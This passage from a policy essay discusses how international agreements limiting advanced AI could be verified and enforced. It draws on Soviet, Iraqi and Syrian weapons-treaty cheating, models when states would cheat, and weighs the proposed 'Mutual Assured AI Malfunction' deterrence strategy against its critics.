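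Monitoring only military computing would be less intrusive, and companies would accept it more readily. But it would rely on each state to declare which chips were military. An army could rent part of a civilian data centre, or take a company's finished model and alter it on an unmonitored cluster. The scheme might still be useful between states that wanted to reassure each other, but it would have to cover civilian chips as well to work against a state that intended to cheat.

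### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about detecting a superintelligence project, because it would need the largest data centres, which are already visible by satellite. No army or economy depends on superintelligence, since it does not yet exist, so a state could open the project to inspection without exposing much else.

For now, a secret military project would probably be hard to hide because of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, though they cannot rule out a hidden one. The new model in the worked example would need about 145,000 chips, and a superintelligence project might need many more. Katzke and Futerman admit that such a project could become easier to hide if developers learned to spread it over many sites, or if better algorithms made it much smaller.

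Inspectors could also easily see a large data centre without knowing what it is for. Companies build enormous ones to train and run commercial models, and a superintelligence project could look like any of them from above. Such a project might even begin as a commercial one and change direction when its models became good enough at AI research. A data centre's size would be clear evidence of a violation only if the agreement limited everyone's largest training runs, including civilian ones.

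Katzke and Futerman suggest separate agreements for narrower systems, such as those that automate cyberattacks or help design biological weapons. A military could make some of these by altering a model it already has, using too few chips for satellites to detect. An informant would probably be more useful for detecting such projects than any device now in development.

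## What happens if a state signs and builds in secret anyway?

The Soviet Union helped write the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It was already making them when it signed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws largely on interviews with scientists who worked on the programme. Zilinskas dates the decision to expand it to 1969–1971, while the United States was closing its own.

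### A weapons programme with a civilian front

In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian biotechnology organisation. Davis (1999) estimates in *Nuclear blindness* that it had 52 sites and employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. The defence ministry's own laboratories probably employed another 15,000. Between them, they prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons and bred antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

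Biotechnology made good cover because a tank that grows cultures for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Very few officials knew the whole plan, and the programme was more secret than the nuclear programme.

Soviet leaders had several motives for running a secret biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern genetics, and Zilinskas thinks he presented it as a weapon because the leadership would not have paid for medicines. The KGB also told the programme's staff that the United States was still making biological weapons in secret. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, and journalists had watched the stocks being destroyed. Four Soviet officials visited the former weapons buildings in 1972, but their leader complained that the visit was superficial. The heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew that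 the Americans had stopped, so distrust explains only part of the decision.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. That same year, a senior British official still called the threat of biological weapons "nebulous". Western governments learned how large the Soviet programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat in January 1991, and a second senior defector confirmed Pasechnik's account in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation that year and promised Britain and the United States access to the military laboratories. Russia never gave them that access, and under Vladimir Putin it again denied that the programme had existed.

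The convention has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues point out that it relies on states to report on themselves and consult each other about suspicions. A state can also complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The United States later rejected a proposed system of checks, partly to protect its companies' secrets.

### Iraq under inspection

Iraq cheated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty by secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, even though the treaty had inspectors. The IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq declared at its Tuwaitha research centre and found none missing. But some of the enrichment work took place in other buildings at the same centre, and in practice the inspectors visited only what Iraq had declared.

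After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. With help from a defector, they found the enrichment equipment that summer. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as the inspectors photographed trucks taking it away. The inspectors later learned that in August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq had started a crash programme to seize the reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring and make a bomb from it. Iraq aimed to do this within about six months, roughly the time between inspections. Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991.

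In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger set of rules, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare much more of its nuclear industry and research. Inspectors can visit at a day's notice or less and take swabs, which may pick up traces of enriched uranium. But the protocol is voluntary, and inspectors still need some idea of where to look. In 2002 an exiled opposition group, rather than inspectors, revealed Iran's secret nuclear work.

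Inspectors took longer to find Iraq's biological weapons, even with their stronger powers. According to Davis, Iraq took equipment for its main factory, Al-Hakam, from nominally civilian plants such as vaccine makers. Iraq later said it had 25 missiles with biological warheads ready by the end of 1990. Inspectors arrived in 1991, but Iraq did not admit to the weapons until 1995, after the inspectors had traced unexplained imports of growth medium and a senior official had defected.

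Governments made the opposite mistake in 2003. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because they believed it was still hiding chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, but it had no stockpiles left.

### Syria and the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger checks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects chemical plants, and any member can ask for a "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects, though none did in the convention's first 25 years.

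Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. But investigators later found that Syrian forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. Syria had secretly kept part of its sarin programme. Chlorine was easier to keep because the convention allows states to have it for water treatment and industry.

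Syria was caught because it used chemical weapons and left victims, but its punishment was light. In 2017 Russia vetoed renewal of the joint UN-OPCW investigation. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which probably mattered little to a government fighting for survival.

### What made cheating easier

| | Soviet biological weapons | Iraqi nuclear weapons | Syrian chemical weapons |
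|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian cover | Strong | Partial, because research reactors are legal but secret enrichment is hard to explain | Strong for chlorine, weak for sarin |
| Inspection rights | None | In practice, declared sites only until 1991 | Broad |
| Military value | Disputed | High | Useful against people without protection |
| Time needed for breakout | Little, because factories were ready for mass production | About six months, by Iraq's own plan | None for the chemicals it had kept |
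| What exposed the cheating | Defectors | A lost war, inspectors and a defector | Use of the weapons |

A ban is not hopeless just because the technology has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the difficulty comes from how those uses affect the information that states can collect and must reveal. Inspectors can check much of the nuclear power and chemical industries, though both are civilian. Swabs helped nuclear inspectors because enriched uranium leaves traces that an innocent laboratory would struggle to explain, whereas a vaccine plant could give a civilian explanation for almost everything it had.

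A state will try harder to build a weapon in secret the more military value it sees in the weapon. American officials said biological weapons had little military use, which made them easier to give up, although Davis says the American programme had produced usable ones. Soviet generals thought the weapons might kill survivors of a nuclear war or offset China's larger population. A hidden weapon cannot deter anyone, but that would matter little for a model that breaks into foreign networks, because it works best when nobody knows about it.

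The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited its uranium and centrifuges to lengthen its breakout time, the time it would need to produce material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year, so that others could respond. It is hard to see how an agreement could create a similar delay for retrained AI models, because retraining can take less than two weeks and a state could prepare the data beforehand as ordinary research. Secret retraining is closer to the Soviet case than to the Iraqi one, but it might need a few dozen people instead of 50,000, which would leave fewer possible defectors.

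### How good does detection have to be?

The race game from earlier gives a rough answer for two bitter rivals. Each gets 0.45 if both are cautious and 0.35 if both are hasty, and a hasty state facing a cautious one gets 0.56. Suppose they agree to be cautious and one of them cheats. With probability p, the other catches it in time and both then race, so the cheat gets 0.35. Otherwise it gets 0.56. On average, cheating pays

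0.56 × (1 − p) + 0.35 × p = 0.56 − 0.21p.

Keeping the agreement yields 0.45, which is better than cheating only if p is more than 0.11/0.21, or about 0.52. A state that thinks it has an even chance of escaping will therefore still cheat, though it expects to gain very little.

A heavier penalty lowers this threshold. If a state caught cheating also loses F, on the same scale, p only has to exceed 0.11/(0.21 + F). A larger prize raises the threshold, because the state has more to gain if nobody catches it. The table shows the chance of detection needed in each case.

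| Payoff if nobody catches the cheat | No extra penalty | Extra penalty of 0.1 | Extra penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 52% | 35% | 27% |
| 0.65 | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 60% | 50% |

An agreement therefore becomes harder to keep as the technology becomes more valuable, unless detection or penalties improve too.

To catch a cheat in time, someone has to notice the project, convince the governments that matter, and do both before the model is ready. If each step has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of all three is 51%, just below the basic threshold. Western governments suspected the Soviet programme for years before they had proof.

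A penalty also deters only if the state expects to suffer it, and some states have an ally that could block it, as Syria had in Russia. If there is a 50% chance that an ally will block a penalty of 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.1, and the threshold rises from 27% to 35%.

False alarms weaken the incentive to comply. If an honest state has a 10% chance that its rival will wrongly accuse it and start racing, its expected payoff from keeping the agreement falls from 0.45 to 0.44, and the basic threshold rises to 57%. Inspectors who accuse too readily can therefore undo some of the benefit of catching more cheats.

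States could instead agree only to monitor each other's AI progress, without capping it. An article in War on the Rocks discusses limited monitoring of this kind between the United States and China. Neither country would have a cap to break, and each would have less reason to fear a surprise. But even this monitoring might reveal valuable secrets, and both countries would remain free to build dangerous models.

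### Penalties short of an attack

The simplest response to cheating is to start racing again. This threat is believable because a state does better to rush if its rival is rushing. But the calculation of whether to cheat already includes the threat, and a disaster is most likely when both states rush.

A leader that shares its technology could suspend the benefits, most quickly by switching off remote access. This would hurt a state that relied on the leader's models much more than it would hurt China, which has its own.

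Refusing to sell chips works more slowly. It limits what a state can build next year, but a military that wants to retrain a model probably has enough chips already. The United States also restricts sales to China now, so it has less left to threaten. If it first agreed to sell some chips, it could then threaten to stop.

Wider sanctions take even longer. Thirteen years passed between the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear work and the 2015 deal. The IAEA can only report a violation to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. They could still impose sanctions on each other, but both would lose a lot of trade.

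The Iran deal had an unusual way around the Security Council veto. Any of the main parties could complain of a serious violation, and the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and no permanent member could stop them. An AI agreement could likewise suspend chip sales or shared benefits automatically unless its members voted otherwise. The two leading powers would have to accept that the procedure might be used against them.

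### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States can sabotage a rival's AI project without a vote. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. Each state knows this, so none should try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could destroy the attacker in return.

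A rival might respond first by spying, then by secretly corrupting a training run, then by openly launching a cyberattack on a data centre or its power supply. Missiles would be the last resort. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the possible targets of a physical strike as the computing and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say such attacks are feasible today because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Some critics doubt that governments would see the danger soon enough to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence and cyber agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*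 (2025) also says that something like MAIM may arise by default, but that it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it.

If sabotage only destroys the forbidden project, and both states then go back to being cautious, a state can't lose by cheating. It gets 0.56 if it escapes and 0.45 if it does not. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, make much the same objection, that a state loses its project whether it stops work or is attacked. To deter as well as a resumed race does, sabotage would have to lower the cheat's payoff by at least another 0.10 through wasted money, wrecked chips and lost time.

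Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It might also choose safer methods if its rivals threatened the riskiest ones most. These are good reasons to expect delay, but the state's project could still succeed.

### Would anyone recognise the warning signs?

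Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, but a bid for superintelligence has no equally obvious sign. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) also finds it unclear where states' red lines on AI are, and warns that a lead of several months could provoke strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure.

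Hendrycks and his co-authors do suggest a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows why this is hard to turn into a rule. The researchers interviewed for it were divided on whether red lines would work. One said that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk people are worried about. For example, a company could exceed a limit on how much code AI writes without getting any closer to superintelligence.

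Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But a state can stay well short of attacking a power grid more easily than it can stay well short of automated research, which they say most frontier companies are planning. Much of the work leading up to the line would also look like normal business.

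Time may also be short. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could set earlier lines with better monitoring. This assumes, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out, that there is some level of progress rivals can both notice and interrupt before it is too late, but nobody has shown where that level is.

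### Can an attack do limited damage?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building large data centres in remote places so that a missile strike would kill fewer civilians. But a centre that trains models may also run services for hospitals and banks far away. Cyberattacks can also spread beyond their target. Around 2010, a program called Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, which Iran replaced, and infected many thousands of computers elsewhere.

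An attack on a data centre is most useful before training finishes. Afterwards the weights can be copied, and the copies would survive the attack. An attack may also lead the state to hide its work. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into secret uranium enrichment, which inspectors missed. Historians disagree about whether the bombing delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer.

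Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour deterrence over racing, worry that secret sabotage and cyberattacks could stop working as data centres become better protected. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. A government would find that advice hard to follow, because the same protection keeps criminals and spies from stealing the model.

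### Would it lead to war?

Rehman and colleagues fear that poor intelligence would lead a state to attack too early. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold similarly warns that sudden advances could take states by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but blame the race for them. They argue that if one state seems close to overwhelming power, others will consider attacking it with or without a theory of deterrence. Agreed steps and regular talks, they say, would at least give each side a way to show alarm before it used missiles. They also reject the charge that MAIM is coercive, because they regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression.

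The reply is fair if the alternative is a race with no rules, but weaker if states could have a verified agreement instead. The invasion of Iraq shows that governments can go to war over weapons that do not exist, even after years of inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear work. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran, which unlike China had no nuclear weapons, fired missiles at an American base in Qatar and then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, so outsiders knew less about what remained of its nuclear program.

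### Enforcing an agreement, or doing without one

The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, since each state relies on its own spies and hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja say more stable forms include verification and enforcement. In their view, deterrence comes first and leads to agreement, because wary rivals will not accept limits unless they can detect and stop violations, and will not build the means to do so without a strong reason.

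MIRI, a research organisation that wants a halt to work on superintelligence, recalls that its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international agreement to stop frontier development, whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Even if the strike were the same, an agreed rule would have some advantages over acting without one. The target would know what it had to avoid, and other governments could examine the evidence and try milder penalties first. A strike on a nuclear power would still risk war.

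Neither version offers much protection against an ordinary military model. A government might risk a war to stop a rival from dominating the world, but it would be very unlikely to risk one because the rival's intelligence agency had retrained a model to break into networks. The rival would know that, so the threat of war would not deter it. A state that discovered such a model would more likely repair its own networks, use the lesser penalties and perhaps retrain a model of its own.
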